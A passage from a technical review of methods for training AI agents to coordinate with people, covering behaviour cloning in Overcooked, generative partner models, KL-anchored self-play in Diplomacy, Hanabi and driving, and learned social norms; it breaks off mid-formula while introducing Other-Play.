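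*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a large language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur can predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. In almost every experiment, it predicted the behaviour of participants whose data it had not seen better than existing cognitive models did.

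However, predicting how a new participant will behave in a familiar experiment is a fairly easy test. If most people repeat the option that was last rewarded, a model can learn this pattern and use it to predict the next participant's choices without understanding the task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* reports on a later study that makes this objection and suggests Centaur was mainly good at memorising patterns. A researcher quoted in the article warns against concluding too early that one model can capture human cognition. Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science when the article was published.

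Predicting a partner also differs from predicting answers in an experiment because a partner reacts to what the agent does. The driving study shows how a learned model can miss these reactions if its data contain none. A model also has little time, about 0.15 seconds per action if it predicts every action in Overcooked at the speed of the recorded human games.

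## Training a partner against an imitation of people

An agent can also train with a model of people in place of a real person. The model hesitates and makes mistakes roughly as people do. Carroll and colleagues did this in 2019 with a plain behaviour-cloned model, and researchers still use their method as a baseline for newer ones.

### From recordings to a practice partner

Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and recorded games of about 1,200 time steps. They dropped games that ended early and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could alone. This left 12 to 17 games, or about 18,000 time steps, per kitchen.

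They split each kitchen's games at random into two halves and cloned a separate model from each. One model became the practice partner and the other became the human proxy for tests, so the trained agent was not tested with the model it had practised with. Because data were scarce, the cloning network received 64 hand-picked features, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player, instead of the full kitchen. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a hand-written rule made them take a random action after three steps in the same position. In three kitchens, most clones paired with a copy of themselves scored about as well as an average person did. In *Forced Coordination* and *Counter Circuit* they scored much lower.

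The practice partner then became part of the environment. If $\pi_{BC}$ is the cloned policy and $T$ gives the probability of each next state, the agent trains in a kitchen with the transition function

$$T'(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{BC}(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

where $b$ is the partner's action. From the agent's side, a blocked corner is now a random event whose probability depends on the situation. To look for the best response to the clone, Carroll and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in many small, limited steps.

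In most kitchens, an agent that trained with the clone from the start never learned to play well. The clone was competent enough to deliver soups without help, so the agent received the shared reward even when it did nothing. The researchers therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced it with training alongside the clone. In *Cramped Room*, the agent trained only with itself for the first 500,000 steps and only with the clone after 3 million, and the share of self-play fell linearly in between. *Forced Coordination* didn't need this schedule, because neither player can earn any reward there alone.

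### Results with the proxy

The comparison included a self-play agent, an agent from *population-based training*, and the practice clone. In population-based training, three agents practised with each other, and the procedure repeatedly replaced the weakest with an altered copy of the best. Every agent in the comparison played 400-step games with the proxy.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves and far worse when paired with the human proxy. With the proxy, they struggled to match even the clone, which had never been trained for reward. The agent trained with the clone as its partner generally did best with the proxy.

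Some loss is unavoidable because the proxy is clumsier than a self-play agent, so no partner could deliver as many soups with it. To measure this loss, the researchers trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself. The self-play agents scored well below it, so the proxy's clumsiness explains only part of their loss. The clone-trained agent came closer, and its remaining shortfall comes from practising with a somewhat different imitation.

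Planning algorithms mostly followed the same pattern, though they were fast enough to run in only two of the kitchens. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step and planned again. Paired with a copy of itself, it scored even higher than the self-play agent did, but its score dropped sharply with the proxy, apparently because it planned as if its partner would move without delay. A planner that was given the proxy's policy did well.

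A planner that used the practice clone as its model of the proxy did very badly. To keep the computation manageable, all players in these experiments always took their most probable action. An error in the human model could lead the planner and the proxy to block each other, and without randomness to separate them, they often stayed in a loop until the game ended.

### The study with 60 people

Tests with the proxy favour the clone-trained agent. The proxy and the clone used in training were made by the same method from the same pool of recordings, so they probably resemble each other more than either resembles a real person. Carroll and colleagues therefore had 60 people play all five kitchens, pairing each person with a single type of agent.

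The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained agent did better than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the rest. In some cases, people scored higher with it than with another person.

The advantage was smaller with people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people work out an agent's habits and adapt to them, which the proxy can't do, and that this adaptation mainly helps the self-play agents. The two sets of results also come from different versions of the agents, because the researchers improved the training settings after the study with people and reran only the simulations.

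The result depends somewhat on which games are included. The researchers excluded 41 games, some because they were broken and many because people mainly got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With these games included, the overall effect fell to F(2,250) = 4.10, and the advantage over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). (The paper reports p < .01 for the overall effect, but this F value corresponds to about .02.) The analysis also seems to count several games by the same person as independent evidence, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

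The agents' behaviour may explain the advantage, although Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative. In *Asymmetric Advantages*, the self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. A self-play agent would wait for soup from the top pot while the person filled the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

In *Coordination Ring*, where self-play agents didn't give way, the clone-trained agent could both lead and follow. When it was carrying a plate to the pot, it kept to the shorter path even if a person was in the way. When it was bringing onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route. But in one of the two positions in *Asymmetric Advantages*, training worked poorly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner.

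### A human model, or just more situations?

Carroll and colleagues themselves raise a rival explanation. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so its partner encounters a wider range of situations. The agent may benefit only from this variety, not from the clone's resemblance to people. If so, researchers could train agents with noisier partners and would not need the recordings.

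The paper gives two reasons to doubt that unfamiliar situations alone explain these failures. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but its agents failed with people much as self-play agents did. Planners can compute a sensible move in any situation, but they also did badly when their model of their partner was wrong.

Neither reason is decisive, because a population of three agents that use the same kind of network and train together has little variety, and the planning results come from only two kitchens. Carroll and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they propose training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) have since trained self-play agents this way with good results in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent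 Coordination*. However, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that varied environments alone did not stop such agents from forming conventions in a simple foraging game.

### Where the imitation breaks down

Behaviour cloning learns only from situations that occurred in recordings of people. Suppose a clone has a 1% chance at each step of making a move that no person would make. The chance that it has made at least one such move is 63% after 100 steps and 98% after 400. Any of these moves can lead to a situation that the recordings don't contain, where the clone's next action is little better than a guess, so one error makes the next more likely.

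Reinforcement learning will exploit the clone's errors if they raise the score. If the clone backs away whenever the agent comes straight at it, the agent learns to walk straight at people. A test with the proxy may not reveal the problem, because the proxy can share the clone's faults.

The clone also doesn't adapt. A person who has been blocked twice at the same corner may wait there the third time, but the clone will behave as it did before. An agent trained only with the clone therefore can't learn to make use of people's ability to adapt. Carroll and colleagues suggest recording people with the current version of the agent, retraining the clone on these games and repeating the process. This would correct some of the errors but would require recruiting new players for every round.

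### Several imitations and scripted tests

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues tried three changes to this method in four new kitchens. They trained agents with several partners instead of one, used theory-of-mind partners in place of some or all of the clones, and started games from situations in the human recordings. The clones learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting weights. The theory-of-mind partners picked a task, such as fetching an onion, and planned a route to it. Settings controlled how far ahead they planned, how often they paused and how readily they stepped aside. The trained agents had memory, so they could in principle recognise during a game what kind of partner they had.

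An average score can hide rare but serious failures. Preliminary games with people didn't help much either, because differences between the people obscured the differences between the agents. Knott and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering and wrote situations in which the right response is obvious:

- The partner already holds a dish and the agent is closest to the onions, so the agent should fetch an onion.
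- The partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the way, so it should move.
- The partner has stopped playing, so the agent should take over the partner's jobs.

Each test came in several variations, because a learned agent may fail over an irrelevant detail such as a spare dish on the counter.

No trained agent scored above 65%. A theory-of-mind agent at its most capable settings scored 86% on tests with unusual situations and 95% on tests with unusual partners. The best clones scored 21% and 45%. Their low scores are consistent with the account of drift, since many of the tests begin in situations that people rarely get into.

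Agents trained with 20 clones did better than agents trained with one, both on the tests and in average score with simulated partners. Training with 20 theory-of-mind partners instead of one usually made no difference or made the agent worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that these partners varied too much for the agent to learn from them. A mix of 10 clones and 10 theory-of-mind partners produced the best average score, but the improvement over 20 clones came entirely from one kitchen. The partners used to calculate that average were also half clones and half theory-of-mind models, which favours an agent trained with the same mix.

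Starting games from human situations helped agents pass more tests, but the average score stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with theory-of-mind partners. This is some evidence against the rival explanation, because if a clone helped only by exposing the agent to more situations, adding still more should probably have raised the score too. The evidence is indirect, since all the agents had trained with some model of people and none of the reported scores come from games with real people.

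### GAMMA: a model that generates partners

Twenty clones trained on the same recordings all imitate the same average player. If half the recorded cooks always carry onions clockwise and half always carry them counterclockwise, a clone that sees only the current situation will pick a direction at random on every trip. Like the Boltzmann-rational model, it doesn't capture people's habits.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, address this with GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation). It uses a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. An encoder reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises the player's style as a list of numbers $z$. A decoder predicts each action $a_t$ from $z$ and the game so far, $\tau_{<t}$. Training maximises

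$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The sum is the behaviour-cloning objective with a style added. The KL term measures how far the encoder's output $q$ departs from a standard normal distribution, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If the styles stay close to that distribution, a $z$ drawn from it should decode into a plausible cook. The agent gets a new partner in every training game, and the partner keeps the same style throughout.

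A few dozen human games are too few to train such a model reliably, so Liang and colleagues first train it on 100,000 games between simulated agents and then adjust it with the human games. They also encode the human games, compute the average style $\bar{z}$, and draw practice partners from $\mathcal{N}(\bar{z}, I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, so most partners have styles near the human average. But if people fall into two distinct groups, the average may lie between them and match neither.

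In the study, 80 people played 60-second games in *Counter Circuit* and in *Multi-strategy Counter*, a harder version where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The simulated partners in the table come from MEP (Maximum Entropy Population), a method that trains partners to behave differently from one another.

| Practice partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
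|---|---|---|
| One human clone | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Simulated partners (MEP) | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of MEP partners | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| The same, steered toward human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The steered version scored highest in both kitchens, but its lead over the single clone in *Multi-strategy Counter* was not significant (p = 0.43). The paper reports improvements of 60% and 43% over the most competitive earlier methods, but the scores in its table give 20% over MEP in *Counter Circuit* and 9% over the single clone in *Multi-strategy Counter*.

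The last two rows give the best indication of what the human games added. The difference is 10 points in *Counter Circuit* and 5 in *Multi-strategy Counter*, though the 5 points could easily be chance, judging by the standard errors. A generative model trained on the human games alone scored higher than a clone in one kitchen and lower in the other, so it was not clearly better.

Earlier work had found that Fictitious Co-Play, which uses only simulated partners, outperformed Carroll and colleagues' method of training with a single human clone. In this study, however, the clone-trained agent beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues did not use the proxy to evaluate agents trained on human clones, because such agents can exploit it in ways that don't carry over to people.

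A generative model also can't produce behaviour that is missing from its data. When Liang and colleagues trained one on a simulated population that had never learned to make tomato soup, the model didn't learn any tomato strategies either.

### Harder partners and larger tasks

Many randomly drawn partners teach the agent little, because it already works well with them. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang et al., 2025) adds a second learner that chooses the style $z$. It looks for partners with high *regret*, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A cook who stands in a corner scores 0 with anyone, so the regret is 0 and the learner gains nothing by choosing that cook. A cook who scores 100 with a copy and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60. The partner model stays fixed,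 so the learner can select difficult cooks but can't train them to sabotage.

In a study with 40 people, this agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method in *Multi-strategy Counter* and about the same as GAMMA in *Counter Circuit*. However, the partner model came from simulated agents, and Chaudhary and colleagues did not compare their agent with the version of GAMMA steered toward human games.

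*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) moved to a much larger task, in which an assistant that cannot see the plan helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-like world. The assistant trains with a model that imitates people. With PPO, most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none and left the work to the human model. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to search for helpful moves. On unfamiliar houses, its assistant built 27% of the structure and cut the human model's building actions from 200 to 158.

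The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real people needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues tried different human models for training the assistant, and the best one combined imitation with search.

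## Self-play held close to human data

An agent that practises with a clone of people can learn to exploit the clone's errors. In self-play, the agent's partners improve along with it, but chance determines which of several equally good conventions they learn. Another approach keeps self-play and the reward for success, but adds a penalty for departing from an *anchor policy*, which is a policy imitated from human data.

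### Reward minus distance

The usual measure of that departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the anchor chooses it with probability $\tau(a)$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the agent's own choices, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is under the agent than under the anchor. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the agent does more of what people rarely do.

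Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method called piKL, in which each player maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Here $u$ is the expected reward, given what the other players do, and $\lambda$ is the price of departing from the anchor. For a single decision with known values $Q(a)$, the best policy is easy to find. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must not change the total, so $Q(a) - \lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ must be the same for every action. This gives

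$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

If the anchor treats all actions alike, this is the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. A useful anchor adds people's habits.

Suppose people choose a customary action 90% of the time and it is worth 0.5, while the alternative is worth 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the two actions have weights of $0.9e^{0.5} \approx 1.48$ and $0.1e^{1} \approx 0.27$, so the customary action has a probability of about 85%. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the alternative has a probability of about 94%. The two are equally likely when $\lambda$ is about 0.23.

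If both actions were worth the same, the customary one would stay at 90% whatever the value of $\lambda$, so even a weak anchor can settle a choice between conventions. In the example of the two cars that must keep to the same side of the road, suppose the anchor keeps left 90% of the time, and each driver repeatedly moves toward the piKL solution for the other's current behaviour. At $\lambda = 0.2$, both end up keeping left wherever they start. At $\lambda = 0.1$, they can settle on the right only if both start out keeping left less than about 36% of the time. Without an anchor, that threshold is 50%, which is roughly where an untrained network starts. With the anchor, two drivers who start at 50% end up keeping left more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 90% for the people they learned the custom from.

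### Search that stays close to human play

In McIlroy-Young and colleagues' tests, adding a tree search to Maia, the network that predicts people's chess moves, made its predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues found that the effect depended on the search settings. Their search explores lines of play, favouring moves that have led to good positions and moves to which the human model assigns high probability. A constant sets the weight of the human model, and earlier theoretical work had shown that this kind of search approximately maximises value with a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of human moves that the search predicted when it explored 50 lines per move.

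| Players predicted | Human model alone | Strong pull to the model | Medium pull | Weak pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains in accuracy are small, but the same kind of search won more than 85% of its games against the human model without search. Search helped most with the strongest chess players, which fits the evidence that better players plan more deeply.

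Ordinary tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once. For each turn, piKL takes candidate orders from one network and estimates the value of the resulting positions with another. The self-play agent DORA works in much the same way, but both of piKL's networks learned from human games. Over many rounds, piKL recomputes each player's policy from the anchor and the average value of each set of orders so far. The early rounds are more random, but the influence of this extra randomness fades, which leaves the formula above. The agent then plays the average of its policies over all rounds.

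With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it beat unpenalised search by about 5% in score and about 6% in predicting people. An agent that plans with a more accurate model of the other six players can apparently win more without becoming less human-like.

### Diplodocus

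A high $\lambda$ works well for predicting what people will do, but an agent should play with a low one to win. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore developed DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), which replaces the single $\lambda$ with a probability distribution over several values. In every round of planning, each player draws a $\lambda$, as if some players followed custom closely and others mostly calculated. After planning, the agent picks its own orders with a low $\lambda$.

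In most turns, the agent drew from four values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 and played with the lowest. If people choose one set of orders nine times as often as another, a player with $\lambda = 0.1$ switches to the rarer set only if it adds at least 22 percentage points to the expected score. At $\lambda = 0.0001$, an advantage of about 0.02 percentage points is enough. On the first turn, the agent used higher values so that its openings would vary and look more like people's.

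Two existing methods are extreme cases of this one. If every player has a $\lambda$ of zero, the result is an ordinary equilibrium, as in DORA. If the agent has a $\lambda$ of zero and the other players have an infinite $\lambda$, the agent plays the best response to a clone. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that people make fewer serious blunders than a clone does, so they use an intermediate setting in which the other players are somewhat more careful than the clone.

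They built this planning into self-play training, kept the human anchor fixed throughout, and named the resulting agents Diplodocus. Diplodocus-High learned among players with $\lambda$ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. In a 200-game tournament, 62 people from beginners to experts played anonymously. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The table also gives the programs' scores in a mixed pool of programs. An average player would score about 14%.

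| Agent | Score among programs | Score among people | Elo rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 18% | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, including programs, who played at least five games. The standard errors of the programs' scores in games with people are 3 to 4 points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than the best response to a clone. The contractor running the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early. But the much larger gap in games among programs also suggests that Diplodocus is better than the best response to a clone. Three expert players who judged the games without knowing which agent was which all picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all named one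 as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

Starting from human play was not enough. An agent that began by imitating people but then trained without a penalty scored 15% in the pool of programs. Like DORA, it became worse at predicting human moves as training continued. Diplodocus-High raised its score and still predicted human moves well.

Meta's agent Cicero, published in 2022, extended this line of work to the full version of Diplomacy, where players negotiate in writing. It combined a language model with planning that was kept close to human play.

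### Hanabi

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, applied the idea to Hanabi. They began by improving the human model, because clones in complex games tend to play worse than the people they imitate. Their clone averaged 19.72 points when paired with itself. They used several values of $\lambda$ to run searches held close to the clone, trained a new model on the resulting games and repeated the process, always with the original clone as the anchor. The new model takes $\lambda$ as an input, which works like a skill setting. It averaged 21.81 points at $\lambda = 10$ and 22.66 at $\lambda = 1$.

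They then trained an agent as a partner for this model. In each situation, the agent picks the action with the highest value of $Q(a) + \lambda\log\tau(a)$, which is also the most probable action under piKL's formula. The agent therefore has little reason to give an odd hint that makes the model play slightly better but would only puzzle a person. During games with people, the agent also searches ahead from its current position to catch bad mistakes in situations that training didn't cover.

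The anchored agent did better with unfamiliar people of varied skill than human experts did in the same role. Experts who played repeatedly with both this agent and a plain best response to a clone scored higher with the anchored agent. These results are more direct evidence about coordination than those from Diplomacy, because a Hanabi player can't gain at a teammate's expense.

### Driving with half an hour of data

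Anchoring an agent by planning on every move is harder in driving, where it must act ten times a second among dozens of road users. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, instead add the penalty to the training objective of the standard PPO algorithm, a method they call HR-PPO (human-regularised PPO). The agent's only reward is 1 point for reaching its destination, and a crash removes it from the scene. The anchor is a clone trained on 200 nine-second scenes of human driving, 30 minutes in total.

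The researchers tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes in which the other cars replayed recorded human journeys. HR-PPO agents collided in 14.7% of cases, compared with 27.3% for plain self-play agents. They also reached their destinations more often (76% against 67%), although they left the road slightly more often. The clone alone reached its destination only 44% of the time, so the agents had learned more than to imitate it. Replaying the human actions in the simulator took cars off the road in over 12% of cases because the recordings were noisy. The agents learned to ignore many of these errors.

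Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained agents with the replayed drivers instead of in self-play. These agents reached their destinations a little less often in the test (73%) but collided less (11.4%), so the results don't show that self-play is better on every measure.

The simulator ran at about 2,000 steps per second, which limited this work to 140 million steps of practice. The policy's collision rate of 14.7% is also far too high for a usable driver. One later project used a much better anchor, and another used far more self-play.

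*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) keeps self-play agents close to a large model trained to predict traffic on the full Waymo dataset of about 500,000 recorded scenes. The model receives the whole scene as input, while each agent observes only its surroundings. The agents receive a reward for actions to which the model assigns high probability, plus a KL penalty. On a standard realism score, which compares speeds, distances between road users and use of the road with recorded traffic, the agents reached 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play, 0.716 for HR-PPO and 0.766 for a leading imitation model. The agents' network was about 50 times smaller than the imitation model and ran about ten times faster.

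Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty. When Chang and colleagues used only the reward for likely actions, realism was no better than with the task reward alone. An agent can maximise the reward for likely actions by always choosing the most likely one, so it loses the variety of human traffic. The KL penalty preserves that variety because it compares whole distributions.

### "Spiced" self-play

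Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, asked how much human data the method needs. Their procedure, which they call *spiced self-play*, has two stages. They train a clone on a small amount of human driving and freeze it. Then they train a new policy from scratch in self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The policy minimises

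$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the settings of the policy network, $o$ is what the agent observes in the situations it gets into, and $\lambda$ is 0.075. Training ran for 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

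The policies in the formula are in the opposite order from piKL's. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ averages over what the agent does, so it mainly punishes actions that people never take. $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$ averages over what the anchor does, so it mainly punishes the agent for dropping something that people do. Suppose people pass a parked van on the left half the time and on the right half the time:

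| Agent's behaviour | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\tau)$, as in piKL | $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\Vert\,\pi)$, as in spiced self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes on the left | 0.69 | infinite |
| Uses both sides equally, but hits the van 1% of the time | infinite | 0.01 |

The spiced version thus relies on the reward to rule out crashes. In the earlier example, with $\lambda = 0.1$, it would give the customary action a probability of about 18%, compared with 6% under piKL. It is also equivalent to behaviour cloning in the situations that the agent itself reaches, with the anchor supplying the probabilities to copy.

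It isn't clear how much the direction matters. HR-PPO uses the same direction as spiced self-play, and *SPACER* uses piKL's. Jacob and colleagues' chess search and Diplomacy planner implied opposite directions, and they did not find the exact form critical.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested their agents on 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic. A collision counts as "at fault" if the agent caused it, so being hit from behind by a recorded car doesn't count. "Success" means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road. SMART, the comparison model, learns by imitation and then by practice in the simulator.

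| Agent | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
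| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions to a third of the self-play rate and less than half of SMART's. The success rate barely changed, however, because the anchored agent left the road more often. Plain self-play is the better comparison for judging the anchor because both agents trained for 20 billion steps. SMART differs from the anchored agent in several ways, and it trained on at most 225 million recorded steps.

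The "30 minutes" covers only the driving that the clone imitated. Self-play also used maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. Repeating this in a new city would require the same kind of information, though it is cheaper to collect than good demonstrations.

The anchor changed the style of driving more than the success rate. Plain self-play agents finished in 38 steps (3.8 seconds) on average, and anchored agents in 64 steps (6.4 seconds). Training used a discount factor of 0.99, so arriving 26 steps later reduces the value of the arrival reward by 23%, which explains why an agent without an anchor hurries. The anchored agents kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions. Their crashes were also milder, with only 2% exceeding a 15-mph change in speed, compared with 23% for plain self-play.

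The agents did worse on the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, causing collisions in 2.1 to 2.8% of cases, but they still did better than plain self-play and SMART. Some of these collisions were almost impossible to avoid, because a replayed car cut in abruptly and could not react to the agent. No people drove in any of these tests.

### Which properties of the anchor matter?

The clone trained on 30 minutes of data succeeded in only 37% of scenes when it controlled a car among replayed traffic, while the agent anchored to it succeeded in 97%. So the anchor doesn't need to be good at the task, but Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't know how sensitive the method is to the clone's driving ability or how the variety in its choices affects the result.

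The two-car example suggests one explanation. If the anchor mainly breaks ties between courses of action that earn about the same reward, it only has to favor the conventional choice in ordinary situations. Training can correct the anchor's other mistakes because they lower the reward. Half an hour of driving may contain enough examples of which side to drive on and how fast to approach a junction, even if it contains few of how to recover from a skid. The 10-minute anchor, whose agents had more collisions in total than plain self-play, may have had too few examples even of these conventions.

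The evidence on realism is harder to interpret. Thirty minutes of data raised the spiced agents' realism score from 0.680 to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. Cornelisse and colleagues take this to suggest that the clone's quality limits the score. But their 30-hour clone succeeded in 67% of scenes with replayed traffic, almost twice as many as the 30-minute clone, and the agents anchored to it were no more realistic. Chang and colleagues' smallest anchor model had a realism score of only 0.636, yet agents anchored to it reached 0.732, close to the result with their best model. Both findings suggest that something other than the anchor's overall quality limits the score. It could be the agents' small networks, the strength of the penalty, or the realism score itself, which Chang and colleagues criticise for rewarding agents that reproduce errors in the recordings.

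An anchor can also pass on habits that nobody wants. If most drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs, the anchor favours doing the same, and a reward that counts only collisions and arrivals won't correct it. Cornelisse and colleagues reduced this risk by imitating only Waymo's own vehicles, which expert drivers drove manually.

### Writing the customs down

Designers can do without an anchor if they put the customs into the reward. GIGAFLOW, a driving system by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), learned cautious and natural-looking driving from self-play at a very large scale, without human demonstrations. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, this took nine separately tuned reward terms and *domain randomisation*, varying the training conditions so that the agent can't rely on any one of them. They consider this approach laborious and brittle because it is hard to predict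 which reward will produce a given behaviour. But they compared their agents with plain self-play and imitation, not with GIGAFLOW, so their results don't show which approach produces better drivers. A designer can also read reward terms and change them one at a time, which an anchor doesn't allow.

A smaller change to the reward may make agents rush less. Chang and colleagues point out that simulators often reward an agent only for arriving and then remove it from the scene, which encourages it to rush. After adding the anchor, they could drop the reward for arriving, and realism improved slightly.

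Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, used human data to find out which customs to write down. In their game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car on crossing paths. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. A collision wipes out both scores and costs the driver 100 points and the pedestrian 150. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the successful ones with the failures. They identified three principles:

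- *Outcome predictability*: it becomes clear early who will go first. The researchers measured this with a network that estimated the chances of each outcome throughout the game.
- *Value alignment*: one player insists on going first and the other gives way. They expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for selfish to 90° for altruistic, and found that the two angles added up to about 90° in good games. (Two players at 45° each would also add up to 90°, so the sum is only a rough indicator.)
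- *Advantage awareness*: the player who is closer or faster at the start usually goes first.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into the instructions for a language model. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. Twenty-four new people then played with this network. Together, person and agent scored nearly four times as much as when the agent was a version given only a description of the game, and 43% more than the human pairs. People's own scores were also higher with this agent than with any of the others.

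The agent with the three principles had a combined score only 12% higher than one simply instructed to avoid risk, which suggests that much of the improvement came from avoiding collisions that sharply reduce the score. The comparison with human pairs also involves different participants and a slightly different schedule of games.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks to copy people's decisions, and none scored as high as the agent with the principles. The network trained only on the best games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, apparently because it never learned to recover once coordination started to fail. However, these networks played only with other programs, and Yang and colleagues did not test self-play with a human anchor, which gives an agent practice in recovering. In the study, the principles also worked as reward terms in reinforcement learning, while agents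 trained only on the game's score did poorly. Designers could therefore combine reward terms for the customs they can name with a human anchor for the rest.

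## Training partners without human data

An anchor policy requires recordings of people doing the task, which don't exist for many tasks, so researchers have also tried to train partners for people entirely in simulation. Some methods keep an agent from choosing at random between equally good conventions. Others train it with partners that follow many different conventions, so that it learns to work with any of them.

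### The odd lever out

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem of arbitrary choices with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking to each other. If they pick the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers look alike and give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9.

A self-play pair that always pulls the same one of the nine ordinary levers earns 1 every time, the highest possible score. Agents from two separate runs may have learned different levers, so they match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever scores lower in self-play, but separately trained agents can both single it out because it is the only one of its kind. If both choose it, they earn 0.9 every time.

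Other-Play makes the agent prefer that lever. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the ordinary levers. The method maximises

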